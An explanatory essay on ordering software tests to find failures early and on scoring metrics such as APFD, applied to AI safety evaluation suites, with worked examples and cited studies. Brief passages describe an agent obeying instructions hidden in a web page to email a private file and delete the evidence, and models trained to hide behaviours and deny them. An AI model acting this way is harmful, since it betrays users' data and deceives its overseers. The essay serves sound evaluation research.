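# Ordering tests to find failures early, and what overlap between orderings predicts for AI safety evaluation suites

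## What test ordering is, and the question it raises for safety evaluation

Test case prioritisation, or test ordering, means choosing the order in which to run software tests so that problems are found early. Programmers use it mostly after changing a program, when they want to know quickly whether the change broke something but running every test may take hours. If the most revealing tests run first, programmers find problems sooner, and if they have to stop halfway, they skip only the tests that looked least useful.

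Evaluators of AI systems face a similar shortage of time and money. A collection of tests for unsafe behaviour can hold thousands of prompts, many tests need several runs each, and often a second AI model has to judge the answers. An evaluator on a limited budget might rank the tests, run the top tenth and stop. Software researchers have measured how far the first tests in different rankings find the same faults, and their results seem to bear on whether stopping there is wise.

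### Why suites outgrew the time available

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change, to gain confidence that the change has not broken behaviour that used to work. The simplest policy is to rerun every test, which Yoo and Harman (2010) call "retest-all" in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*. They note that this can come to require too many resources to be practical, because test suites tend to grow as software evolves.

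*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes one continuously changing codebase. Over 122 rounds of development, the number of unit tests (small tests of single components) grew from about 6,400 to 10,913, and the time for a full regression run grew from about 90 minutes to about 150. The developers responded by adding a quick mode that covers one scenario per platform. They run it every round and run the full suite once a week. The quick mode's run time also grew, from about 25 minutes to about 40.

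At large companies, the load comes as much from the number of changes as from the length of the suite. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) comes from a company that manages over 40,000 code repositories, the largest of which receive up to 100 changes a day. Running the full suite after each change is impractical, so tests accumulate and run in a batch at night. *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (2025) describes a firm working on autonomous driving whose 6,500 developers trigger about 28 million test runs a day, on up to 37,000 virtual processors at once. Lou et al., surveying earlier work, cite more than 100 million tests a day at Google and a report that regression testing accounts for 80% of testing costs. The 80% figure is second-hand, and the share probably varies a lot between firms.

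In *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments* (2025), testing time includes setting up the test environment and checking the results, as well as running the tests. The paper also extends the classic definition of regression testing, which compares one version of a program with the next, to the continuous stream of versions that teams now produce.

### Ordering, selecting and reducing

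Testers who cannot run everything have more than one way to cope, and the differences matter for what happens to the tests left out.

*Reduction*, also called minimisation, permanently removes tests. Suppose a team has a list of requirements, such as "some test must execute this line of code". The team can delete a test as redundant if the remaining tests still meet every requirement. Yoo and Harman point out that a team could use the same methods to set tests aside temporarily, but the term usually means permanent removal.

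*Selection* picks a new set of tests for each change. A tool finds the parts of the program that changed and chooses the tests that exercise them. The saving can be modest. On one key project in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration*, an existing selection tool typically kept 40–50% of the suite. This kind of selection also looks hard to apply to AI models, because it depends on a map from tests to pieces of code. Further training can change a model's behaviour in many places at once, and it leaves no list of changed functions.

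*Ordering* keeps every test and changes only the sequence in which they run. Gregg Rothermel and colleagues formally defined the problem, and *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Luo, Moran and Poshyvanyk, 2016) restates their definition. Given a test suite and a function that scores every possible order of its tests, with higher scores being better, the task is to find an order with the highest score.

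The statement does not specify the function. Testers normally choose one that rewards finding faults early, such as the score known as APFD, though a team could equally reward early coverage of the most dangerous features. The best permutation is hard to find because even ten tests allow more than 3.6 million sequences. A more serious problem is that nobody can compute how early an ordering finds faults without knowing which tests find which faults, which is what testers run the tests to find out. Practical techniques therefore rank tests by information available beforehand. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference guide to software engineering, lists code coverage, similarity between tests and risk among the usual criteria.

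A tester can get a selection of any size from an ordering by running only that many tests from the start. The *cut point* is the share of the ordering that the tester runs, such as the first 10%. Yoo and Harman caution that the tests above a cut point may not be the best set of that size, since an ordering has to do reasonably well wherever testing stops. They illustrate this with an example by Tallam and Gupta that has five tests and six requirements. One test meets three requirements, and three others meet two each and together meet all six. With time for one test, the best choice is the one that meets three requirements. With time for three tests, the best choice is the three that together meet all six, but an ordering that begins with the first test would meet only five by then, so no ordering is best at both cut points.

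Prioritisation, as Yoo and Harman define it, assumes that every test may run but that testing may stop at an arbitrary point. A team that decides in advance to run only the first 10% of tests for a single release is doing selection instead. If it applies the same cutoff and ordering to every release, it has reduced the suite, because the remaining tests never run. The autonomous driving firm in *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* guards against this by running a trimmed set of tests before a change enters the shared code, then the full set afterwards as a fail-safe.

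Such accounts from working companies are fairly rare. Greca, Miranda and Bertolino (2023), in *State of Practical Applicability of Regression Testing Research*, reviewed 79 studies with some claim to industrial relevance. Few of the proposed methods had been tried on industrial or large open-source systems, and fewer still were in use. The evidence available to AI evaluators is therefore mostly experimental, with no long record of teams relying on these methods.

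### Tests, faults and failures

A *test case* is one input with a rule for judging the result. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* adds timing, procedure and the state of the system to the definition, because the same input can produce different behaviour under different conditions. A *test suite* is a set of test cases.

Testers distinguish a *fault*, which is a defect in the system such as a wrong line of code, from a *failure*, which is a wrong result that someone observes. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international certification body for testers, traces faults back to human errors. Some faults cause a failure every time the program executes them, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. One fault may also produce many failures, so an ordering that finds twenty failures early may have found twenty faults or only one. According to the *SWEBOK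 Guide V4.0*, no theory can determine in general which fault caused a failure.

*Recall* is the share of all failures (or faults, in studies that count those) that a set of tests has found. Calculating it requires knowing the total, but real programs rarely come with a complete list of their defects, so researchers often plant defects themselves. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with a small artificial fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test detects the mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the copy.

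Even a complete test suite can miss faults. Luo and colleagues had 1,122 mutants for one of the 30 Java programs they studied, and the program's full suite could detect only 412 of them. An ordering that found all 412 in its first few tests would have perfect recall relative to the suite but would still miss about 63% of the mutants. Some of those may not change the program's behaviour at all, so the true gap may be smaller, but reordering the tests cannot reduce it. As Edsger Dijkstra observed decades ago, testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. This limit applies even when every test is run, and a shortened run can miss more.

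### What a safety evaluation suite contains

A *safety evaluation suite* is a collection of test cases meant to reveal unsafe behaviour in an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for testing AI models, builds each evaluation from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the inputs, typically with a reference answer or guidance for grading. The solver obtains a response by sending a prompt to a model or by running an agent, which is a model that takes many steps and uses software tools. In one example from the documentation, an agent types commands on an isolated computer to find a hidden string of text, with at most three attempts and 30 messages.

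The *scorer*, which software testers would call an oracle, then decides whether the response passes. For a conventional program, the oracle often just compares the output with the right answer. In a safety suite, it is commonly a judge model with a written rubric and a threshold for what counts as unsafe, so changing the judge or rubric can change the list of failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares three kinds of grader. Graders written in code are fast and cheap but mark down valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free text, but they cost more, their verdicts vary between runs, and they need calibration against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. A scorer can also fail a good response. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it used a loophole in the booking policy to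 find a better solution for the customer than the test's writers had foreseen.

The system under test also varies between runs. A model may refuse a dangerous request once and comply the next time, so evaluators repeat each test. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial. It gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which will pass three in a row about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if a model behaved unsafely in a quarter of its runs, a three-trial check would miss the behaviour about 42% of the time.

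A suite of 2,000 prompts with five trials each needs 10,000 responses from the model, and a judge model makes 10,000 more calls to grade them. Agent tasks cost more because a single trial is a long series of calls inside an environment that someone has to build and reset. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and lets users set limits on time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It can also run just the first 50 samples of a dataset, which the documentation recommends while an evaluation is still in development. This is already an ordering with a cut point, though nobody chose the order to find failures.

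For a well-behaved model, most of this money goes to tests that it passes. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with low pass rates, from regression evaluations, which check that a system still does what it used to do and should have a pass rate near 100%. A safety suite for a model already trained to refuse harmful requests is closer to a regression evaluation. Failures are rare, which makes it attractive to run the tests most likely to fail first.

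Sparse failures also differ in severity, and the usual scores hide this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are published test suites with a standard way of scoring. It found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail proportions and that only 36 distinguished levels of severity. If every failure counts equally, a shortened run can keep 95% of the failures and still miss the most serious one. The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for predefined, known risks, so high recall on such a suite covers only the failures its designers thought to look for.

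### Stopping at the first tenth

Suppose an evaluator orders the prompts in a safety suite twice, first by how often similar prompts caused failures in earlier models and then with the most dissimilar prompts first. The evaluator runs the first 10% of each ordering, and the two runs produce mostly the same failures. Is that overlap a reason to stop testing?

If two separately produced test orderings find the same failures, that suggests there may be few others to find. But they may also agree because both favor the same kinds of tests. Agreement measures how much the two sets of discovered failures overlap, while recall measures the share of all discoverable failures that an ordering has found. If a suite could reveal 100 failures and two orderings each find the same 20, they agree completely but miss the other 80.

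Christopher Henard and colleagues reported in 2016 that test-ordering techniques with access to a program's code found many of the same faults early as techniques without it. Luo and colleagues found little agreement between techniques that only read the code and techniques that use records of the program running.

Both groups counted mutants in conventional programs, where researchers know exactly which faults they planted. When an AI model gives harmful answers to forty rewordings of one request, the evaluator does not know how many faults are behind them and has to choose whether to record forty failures or one. That choice can substantially change how much two orderings agree.

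## Deciding what counts as one failure

If a model gives harmful answers to forty rewordings of one request, an evaluator could reasonably record forty failures, three or one. There are forty failing prompts, but grouping the answers by similarity might produce three clusters. If every rewording works because the model applies weaker safeguards whenever a user claims to be a doctor, there is only one underlying behaviour.

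The best unit to count depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how often users will get harmful answers needs to count answers or prompts. A company deciding what to fix with further training will find a list of behaviours more useful, because one fix may work for every prompt that triggers the same behaviour. Recall and overlap are both fractions of whatever the evaluator counts, so changing the unit can change both a lot even if the model and the tests stay the same.

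### Ten tests and eight failures

Suppose a safety suite has ten tests, t1 to t10, which together can reveal eight different failures, f1 to f8. A single test can reveal several failures if it is a long agent task. In t1, for example, an agent might read a web page that contains hidden instructions, then open a private file (f1), email its contents to a stranger (f2) and delete the sent message (f3). A *detection matrix* is a table of which test reveals which failure:

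| Test | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | f7 | f8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| t2 | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| t3 | | | | | | | ✓ | |
| t4 | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| t5 | ✓ | | | | | | | |
| t6 | | | | ✓ | | | | |
| t7 to t10 | | | | | | | | |

Six of the ten tests find something. But t5 finds only f1, which t1 also finds, and t6 finds only f4, which t2 also finds.

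Suppose the evaluator investigates and concludes that f1, f2 and f3 all come from one behaviour, obeying instructions hidden in web pages. Another behaviour explains f4, f5 and f6, while f7 and f8 each come from a separate behaviour. The eight failures then come from four behaviours.

Suppose one ordering starts with t1 and t2, another starts with t5 and t6, and the evaluator stops each after two tests. Overlap here means the number of items both runs found, divided by the number at least one run found.

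| Unit counted | Total in the suite | Recall of t1 and t2 | Recall of t5 and t6 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 6 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Failures | 8 | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| Behaviours | 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Someone comparing failing tests would conclude that the two runs have nothing in common, and someone comparing behaviours would conclude that they are interchangeable.

Coarser units can also lower overlap. If one run consists of t1 and t3 and the other of t1 and t4, they share three of five failures (60%) but only one of three behaviours (33%), because the shared behaviour produced three failures.

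### Known faults in software

Software researchers who use mutants avoid most of this ambiguity. They plant one fault in each mutant, so before running any tests they know the columns of the detection matrix and the total number of faults, which they need to calculate recall.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), which uses mutants to judge tests, includes two problems with mutants among its limitations. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, and counting them makes recall look too low. Mutants also may not be independent. If every test that detects one mutant also detects five others, a single success counts six times. Mutants may also differ from the mistakes programmers really make, so researchers keep collections of real bugs as well. *EduPluginBench* (2026) gives Defects4J as an example.

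Without a known list, counting is much harder, even for ordinary programs. Fuzzing tools test a program by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. For *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), researchers fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool, and collected about 57,000 crashing inputs. The fuzzers saved each one as a distinct crash because it took a new path through the code. To find out how many bugs were involved, the researchers built 812 versions of the program from its later history and ran every crashing input on each. If an input stopped crashing the program after a fix, they attributed the crash to the bug that the fix had removed. They traced nearly all the crashes to nine bugs.

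A common shortcut is to group crashes by the chain of functions running when the program failed. This produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, which is far better than 57,000 but still about 66 times the number of bugs. It also made the opposite error, with about 16% of the groups containing crashes from more than one bug. One rare bug never had a group to itself, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have discarded it as a duplicate. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes the same two errors in fuzzing of firmware, the software built into devices.

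The unit also affected how the two tools compared. One fuzzer, AFLFast, found many more crashing inputs than its predecessor AFL, a highly significant difference (p = 10⁻¹⁰). Its lead in bugs was small and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Three of the nine bugs accounted for about 98% of the crashes. Every run found those three and no run found all nine, so crash counts were nearly useless for telling which runs had found the rarer bugs.

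### Grouping an AI model's failures

Nobody can replay a neural network's bug fixes in this way, because developers change its behaviour by retraining it rather than editing a faulty line. Researchers instead estimate the number of distinct faults by grouping failures that look alike.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) introduced a version of this for image classifiers. A separate network turns each misclassified image into numerical features. The method compresses those features and uses a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of similar images. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set is credited with finding it if the set contains at least one image from the cluster. The researchers inspected the features that images in a cluster shared and judged that these features pointed to a common cause. They presented the result as an approximation,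 since images can look alike and still fail for different reasons.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, used these clusters to compare ways of choosing test images, because they considered raw failure counts "highly misleading". For one classifier with 10,000 test images, they estimated 319 faults. Their score divides the number of faults found by the total number of faults or the number of tests run, whichever is smaller. With 100 tests, their technique scored 0.75, finding about 75 faults, or 24% of the 319. With 300 tests, its score fell to 0.57, although it found about 171 faults, or 54%. Dividing by the number of tests is a fair way to judge how well a technique used a small number of them, but an evaluator who read 0.75 as recall would think that 25% of the faults remained undetected, when the actual figure was about 76%.

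For language models, the groups can be much broader. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studied agents that take unsafe actions with software tools and sorted 4,972 unsafe runs into four modes, such as complying without resistance or acknowledging a risk and then acting anyway. Four well-chosen runs would cover every mode, giving 100% recall with less than 0.1% of the unsafe runs. The modes also describe how the model reasoned more than what harm it did. In legal scenarios, 629 of 636 unsafe runs fell into the mode of acknowledging the risk and acting anyway. The paper sorted the runs by keyword and did not formally check whether human annotators would agree, so the proportions are rough.

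A clustering algorithm will also often find more groups simply because it has more failures to sort. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864, and interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be right, but the correlation alone doesn't show it, because weaker models also give the algorithm more failures to sort.

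The closest AI counterpart to a set of mutants is a set of models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. The planted behaviour is known, and it clearly counts as one failure however many prompts expose it. But behaviours that the researchers instilled with synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those they instilled with demonstrations. Recall on planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to recall on behaviours that arise by accident, much as mutants may be a poor guide to real bugs.

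### Prompts that fail only some of the time

In the ten-test example, a test either reveals a failure or does not. A language model's answers vary between runs, so each cell of the matrix holds a probability instead of a tick.

Let p be the probability that one response to a prompt is a failure. The chance that one response is safe is 1 − p. If the responses are independent, the chance that all of N responses are safe is (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

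1 − (1 − p)^N

If a prompt fails once in a hundred responses (p = 0.01), the chance of catching a failure with five samples is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The chance rises to about 78% with 150 samples and 95% with about 300.

Prompts with unstable results are common. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models and collected 20 responses to each prompt at various levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). With randomness set to zero, 5–12% still did, partly because the judge could give different verdicts on the same text.

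Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured what this does to failure counts. They ran 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark through a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. The share of unsafe responses barely moved, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. (They went on to rank the apparently safe prompts for deeper sampling.)

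Of the 771 prompts that failed in the short run, 764 also failed in the long one. The overlap between the two lists of failing prompts is 764 out of 1,561, or 49%. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the overlap is only 26%. Both runs used the same prompts, model and scorer, so two evaluators who differ only in the number of samples they take could get lists that look very different.

Taking more samples does not lead to a final, correct list either. A prompt that fails once in a thousand responses has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in 150. The scorer's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, and its errors are independent, about 14% of prompts that never fail will appear on the list after 150 samples each. An evaluator can avoid an ever-growing list by defining a failing prompt as one whose failure rate exceeds some level, such as 1%, and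 then estimating that rate.

Comparisons are misleading if the two sides count results by different rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) discusses a published comparison of two methods for getting models to comply with harmful requests. One method got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the other got a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The success rates were 89% and 31%, but the extra tries alone could account for much of the gap.

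A smaller study, Broadwater's (2026) *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, focused on repeated sampling. It borrowed the idea from engineers who stress electronic parts to make them fail sooner. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A shallow test took three responses per prompt with the randomness setting at zero. A deeper test took 100 responses at the same setting, then 50 and 20 at two higher ones. For every model, the deeper test left fewer prompts with no failures, as the formula predicts. Estimates of the failure rate stabilized after roughly 20–50 samples per prompt. Broadwater estimates that taking 50 samples on each of 225 prompts would cost only about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three samples.

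In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had nearly equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deeper test at zero randomness, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses failed and 19.5% of Gemma's did. Broadwater treats this as evidence that shallow tests hide real differences between models. But depth alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because taking more samples makes an average more precise without pushing it up. The shallow test also gave half credit to some responses that the deeper test counted as failures, but even with that half credit, Gemma would score about 0.88 on the deeper test, well below 0.978. The two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge graded the responses.

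The comparison between the models also depended on which responses counted as failures. Broadwater tried three definitions on the same 9,000 responses per model:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.25 |
| Also failing to refuse clearly | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.37 |
| Also gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.49 |

Gemma often discussed a harmful request without clearly refusing it, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes produced nonsense. Gemma's failure rate is two and a half to eleven times as high as GPT-OSS-20B's, depending on the definition of failure.

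### The scorer decides what gets counted

Even with a fixed definition of failure, evaluators need a scorer to apply it, and scorers often disagree about individual responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated scorers to the same 1,040 responses. The scorers ranged from a search for refusal phrases to judge models with detailed criteria. All eight agreed in flagging 10 responses and passing 918, but they split on the other 112. Of the 122 responses that at least one scorer flagged, all eight flagged only 8%.

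Similar failure rates can hide this disagreement. One judge model, which rated harm from 1 to 5, flagged 48 responses as harmful. A human annotator also flagged 48, so both failure rates were 4.6%. But they agreed on only 32 of the 64 responses that at least one of them flagged, an overlap of 50%. The scorer closest to the annotator had an overlap of 70%. All the human labels came from one of the paper's authors, and another annotator might have judged some responses differently.

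The threshold also affects the rate. The 1-to-5 judge's rate was 4.6% when every score of 3 or more counted, but the same scores would have given 1.3% if only a 5 counted. Many researchers do not choose their criteria deliberately. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful output from models and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judge models agreed more closely on violence than on advice in regulated fields. One judge, Haiku, labelled most responses in those fields unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all.

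Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, designed an experiment to measure how much of the difference between safety suites comes from their scorers and how much from their prompts. They used five benchmarks whose harm categories all derive from AI companies' usage policies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. They applied all five scorers to all five sets of prompts, making 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard ones, three that other developers had altered to remove refusals, and six that developers had trained further, some of them for fields such as finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so random variation in the model's output could not explain any disagreement between the scorers.

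Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's unsafe rate varied more when they changed the scorer and kept the prompts (median standard deviation 0.155) than when they changed the prompts and kept the scorer (0.099). The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, and they call this result suggestive, given the small sample. The choice of benchmark also changed how some models ranked against one another.

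The answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts show how far apart the scorers could be:

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.12 |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | 0.29 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer instead of a refusal | 0.45 |
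| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 0.97 |

The scorers disagreed mostly on grey areas, such as a response that explains how someone could misuse surveillance cameras but gives no step-by-step instructions. The experiment cannot show which part of a scorer is responsible, because each scorer combines a judge model, a rubric and a threshold, and the researchers swapped all three at once.

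A gap this wide limits overlap regardless of which responses each scorer flags. If one scorer flags 12% of a set of responses and another flags 97%, the overlap cannot exceed 12/97, or about 12%, even if the second flags everything the first does. A scorer that flags nearly every answer can also create overlap between test suites, because it will find failures in nearly every category of harm. Two suites that both use it will seem to expose the same weaknesses in almost any model.

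Evaluators can remove this problem with fairly little effort by saving the responses from both suites and regrading them all with one scorer at one threshold, without rerunning the model. They should still check some of the verdicts by hand, since a shared scorer can make the same mistakes on both suites. Until one scorer has graded both, the overlap between them means little, because it may reflect the scorers more than the model.

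## Scoring an ordering with the APFD metric

Once evaluators have decided what counts as a failure, they can measure how early an ordering finds the failures in a suite. The usual measure is the *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD, which Gregg Rothermel, Sebastian Elbaum and colleagues introduced around 2000. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that the ordering finds faults earlier. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021), a review of the research, found that APFD was the most widely used score for orderings. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) used APFD for that reason.

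### Calculating the score

Suppose a suite has n tests that can find m faults between them. For each fault i, TFᵢ is the position in the ordering of the first test that finds it. If the seventh test is the first to reveal a fault, its TF is 7, and it makes no difference whether the ninth test reveals it again. The score is

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

This is the area under a curve. Imagine a graph with the share of tests run along the bottom and the share of faults found up the side, with straight lines joining the points. Each fault accounts for 1/m of the height. Its contribution is zero until the test that first finds it, climbs to 1/m over the width of that test, and stays there for the remaining n − TFᵢ tests. Each test takes up 1/n of the width, so the fault adds an area of

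(1/m) × [(n − TFᵢ)/n + 1/(2n)]

The 1/(2n) term comes from the climb, which is a triangle with half the area of a rectangle one test wide and equally tall. Adding the areas for all m faults gives the APFD formula, so the score is the average share of faults found over the whole run.

The formula also works with failures in place of faults, which helps when nobody knows how many faults there are. In the detection matrix with ten tests and eight failures, n is 10 and m is 8. Suppose ordering A runs t1, t3, t2 and t4, then t5 to t10. It finds f1, f2 and f3 at position 1, f7 at position 2, f4, f5 and f6 at position 3, and f8 at position 4. The positions add up to 3 + 2 + 9 + 4 = 18, so

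APFD = 1 − 18/80 + 1/20 = 0.825

Here are two more orderings and the best possible one, all of which also end with t5 to t10:

| Ordering | First four tests | Sum of positions | APFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | t1, t3, t2, t4 | 18 | 0.825 |
| B | t2, t4, t1, t3 | 18 | 0.825 |
| C | t1, t4, t2, t3 | 18 | 0.825 |
| Best | t1, t2, t3, t4 | 16 | 0.85 |

The worst possible ordering runs the four tests that find nothing first and t1 and t2 last, and it scores 0.25. A random ordering scores about 0.55 on average, slightly above one half because two of the failures each have two tests that can reveal them.

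### What the score leaves out

APFD counts only the faults that the suite can find, as does recall relative to a suite. In *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform*, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) extended their earlier comparison to 58 Java programs. They calculated their scores from the 45% of mutants that the programs' tests could detect.

The score also does not depend on which faults are found first. Orderings A and B have the same APFD, though after two tests they have found no failures in common. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell whether the orderings are nearly identical or complementary.

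For an evaluator who plans to stop early, a bigger problem is that APFD averages over the whole run. Ordering A finds its last failure with the fourth test, and its curve stays at 100% for the other six tests, which contribute 0.6 of its 0.825. Another ordering starts with t1 and t2, continues with t5 to t10, and leaves t3 and t4 until last. Its failure positions add up to 28, so its APFD is only 0.70. But after two tests it has found six of the eight failures, while ordering A has found four, so an evaluator who can run only two tests should prefer it despite its lower score.

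APFD is unreliable when failures are very rare, as *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* warns. If only one test in 1,000 fails, the score depends entirely on where that test falls, and a random ordering has a one-in-ten chance of scoring above 0.90. An evaluator would need to average scores over many models or versions before concluding that the ordering is better than random.

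If no test fails, m is zero and APFD is undefined. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) found that earlier work had given such runs a score of 1, which inflated the averages. Suppose an evaluator scores an ordering separately on ten categories of risk, and the model fails in only one, where the ordering does no better than chance and scores 0.5. Giving the other nine a score of 1 raises the average to 0.95. The 2020 paper reported no APFD for runs without failures and also dropped runs with fewer than six tests, since there is little to learn from the order of so few.

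### Adding cost and severity

APFD gives every test the same width on the graph and every fault the same height, so it suits only cases where test costs and fault severities are uniform. *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization* (Elbaum and Malishevsky, 2001) pointed out this limitation and proposed a version, now called APFDc, that allows both to vary.

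Let sᵢ be the severity of fault i. Let Rᵢ be the cost of all the tests from the one that first finds fault i to the end of the ordering, minus half the cost of that first test. Then

APFDc = (s₁R₁ + s₂R₂ + … + sₘRₘ) / [total cost of all tests × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)]

This is still the area under a curve, but the horizontal axis now shows the share of the budget spent and the vertical axis shows the share of total severity found. If all tests cost the same and all faults are equally severe, the result equals APFD.

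Suppose t1 and t2 are long agent tasks that cost $10 each and the other eight tests are single prompts that cost $1 each. The third column below gives the scores for this case, with all failures equally severe. In the last column, all tests cost the same, but f8 is ten times as severe as any other failure.

| First four tests | APFD | APFDc with costly t1 and t2 | APFDc with severe f8 |
|---|---|---|---|
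| A: t1, t3, t2, t4 | 0.825 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B: t2, t4, t1, t3 | 0.825 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| C: t1, t4, t2, t3 | 0.825 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| t1, t2, t3, t4 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| t3, t4, t1, t2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

With realistic costs, the orderings with the best and worst APFD swap places as first and last of the five. The one with the worst APFD now ranks first because it finds two failures for $2 before spending $20 on the agent tasks. Accounting for severity separates A from B and C, because B and C run t4 second and so find f8 earlier.

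Accounting for running time also changed the results on real programs. Luo and colleagues timed each test and compared APFD with APFDc. The two scores generally agreed when the researchers ordered whole files of tests, but agreed less when they ordered individual tests within those files. Two techniques that use records of the program running had higher APFD scores than every technique that uses only the code. But a technique that uses only the code had the highest average APFDc, although the differences between techniques were not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between programs.

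Luo and colleagues treated all faults as equally severe because they found no clearly defined way to estimate severity and no widely used tool for collecting it. That was reasonable for mutants, which don't affect real users, but it means that their APFDc results account for cost and not severity. Severity is harder to ignore in industry. *Prioritization of Test Cases with Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities* describes certification tests for three smart TV applications, where test times and severities varied so much that most existing metrics were unsuitable, and proposes a new one.

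An AI evaluator can measure cost fairly easily from the bill for model calls, but has to judge severity, such as whether instructions for making a weapon are ten times or a thousand times as bad as an insult. The choice of weights can change which ordering scores highest, so evaluators should set them before seeing the results. They can also try several sets of weights and check whether the same ordering scores highest with each.

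### Scoring a run that stops early

APFD also requires the tester to run every test, or at least to know what every test would have found. Normalised APFD, or NAPFD, is a version for runs that stop early. Let p be the run's recall, counting only faults that the full suite can find. Let n now be the number of tests actually run, and set TFᵢ to zero for any fault the run did not reach. Then

NAPFD = p − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n × m) + p / (2n)

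If ordering A stops after two tests, it has found four of the eight failures, so p is 0.5. The positions add up to 3 + 2 = 5, which gives

NAPFD = 0.5 − 5/16 + 0.5/4 = 0.3125

B and C also score 0.3125. An ordering that starts with t1 and t2 scores 0.375, the highest possible for two tests, regardless of how the remaining tests are ordered. An evaluator who can run only two tests would therefore choose correctly using NAPFD but could choose wrongly using APFD.

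APFD values are comparable only between runs of the same length. Ordering A scores 0.3125 after two tests, 0.5625 after four and 0.825 after ten. It finds every failure within the first four tests, but its score keeps rising after that because the flat part of the curve gets longer.

Papers also write the formula differently. *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (2018) counts failing tests instead of faults, and its printed formula divides the sum of positions by the number of failing tests found instead of the number that exist. The two versions agree when a run finds every failing test, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, the suite has six failing tests, and the first two tests of ordering A are among them. If a run stops after those two, the usual formula gives 0.17 and the printed one gives −0.33, even though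 no other pair of tests could find more failures.

Both versions depend on recall, so a researcher can calculate them for an older model that was tested on the whole suite, but not for a new model that has been tested on only the first tenth.
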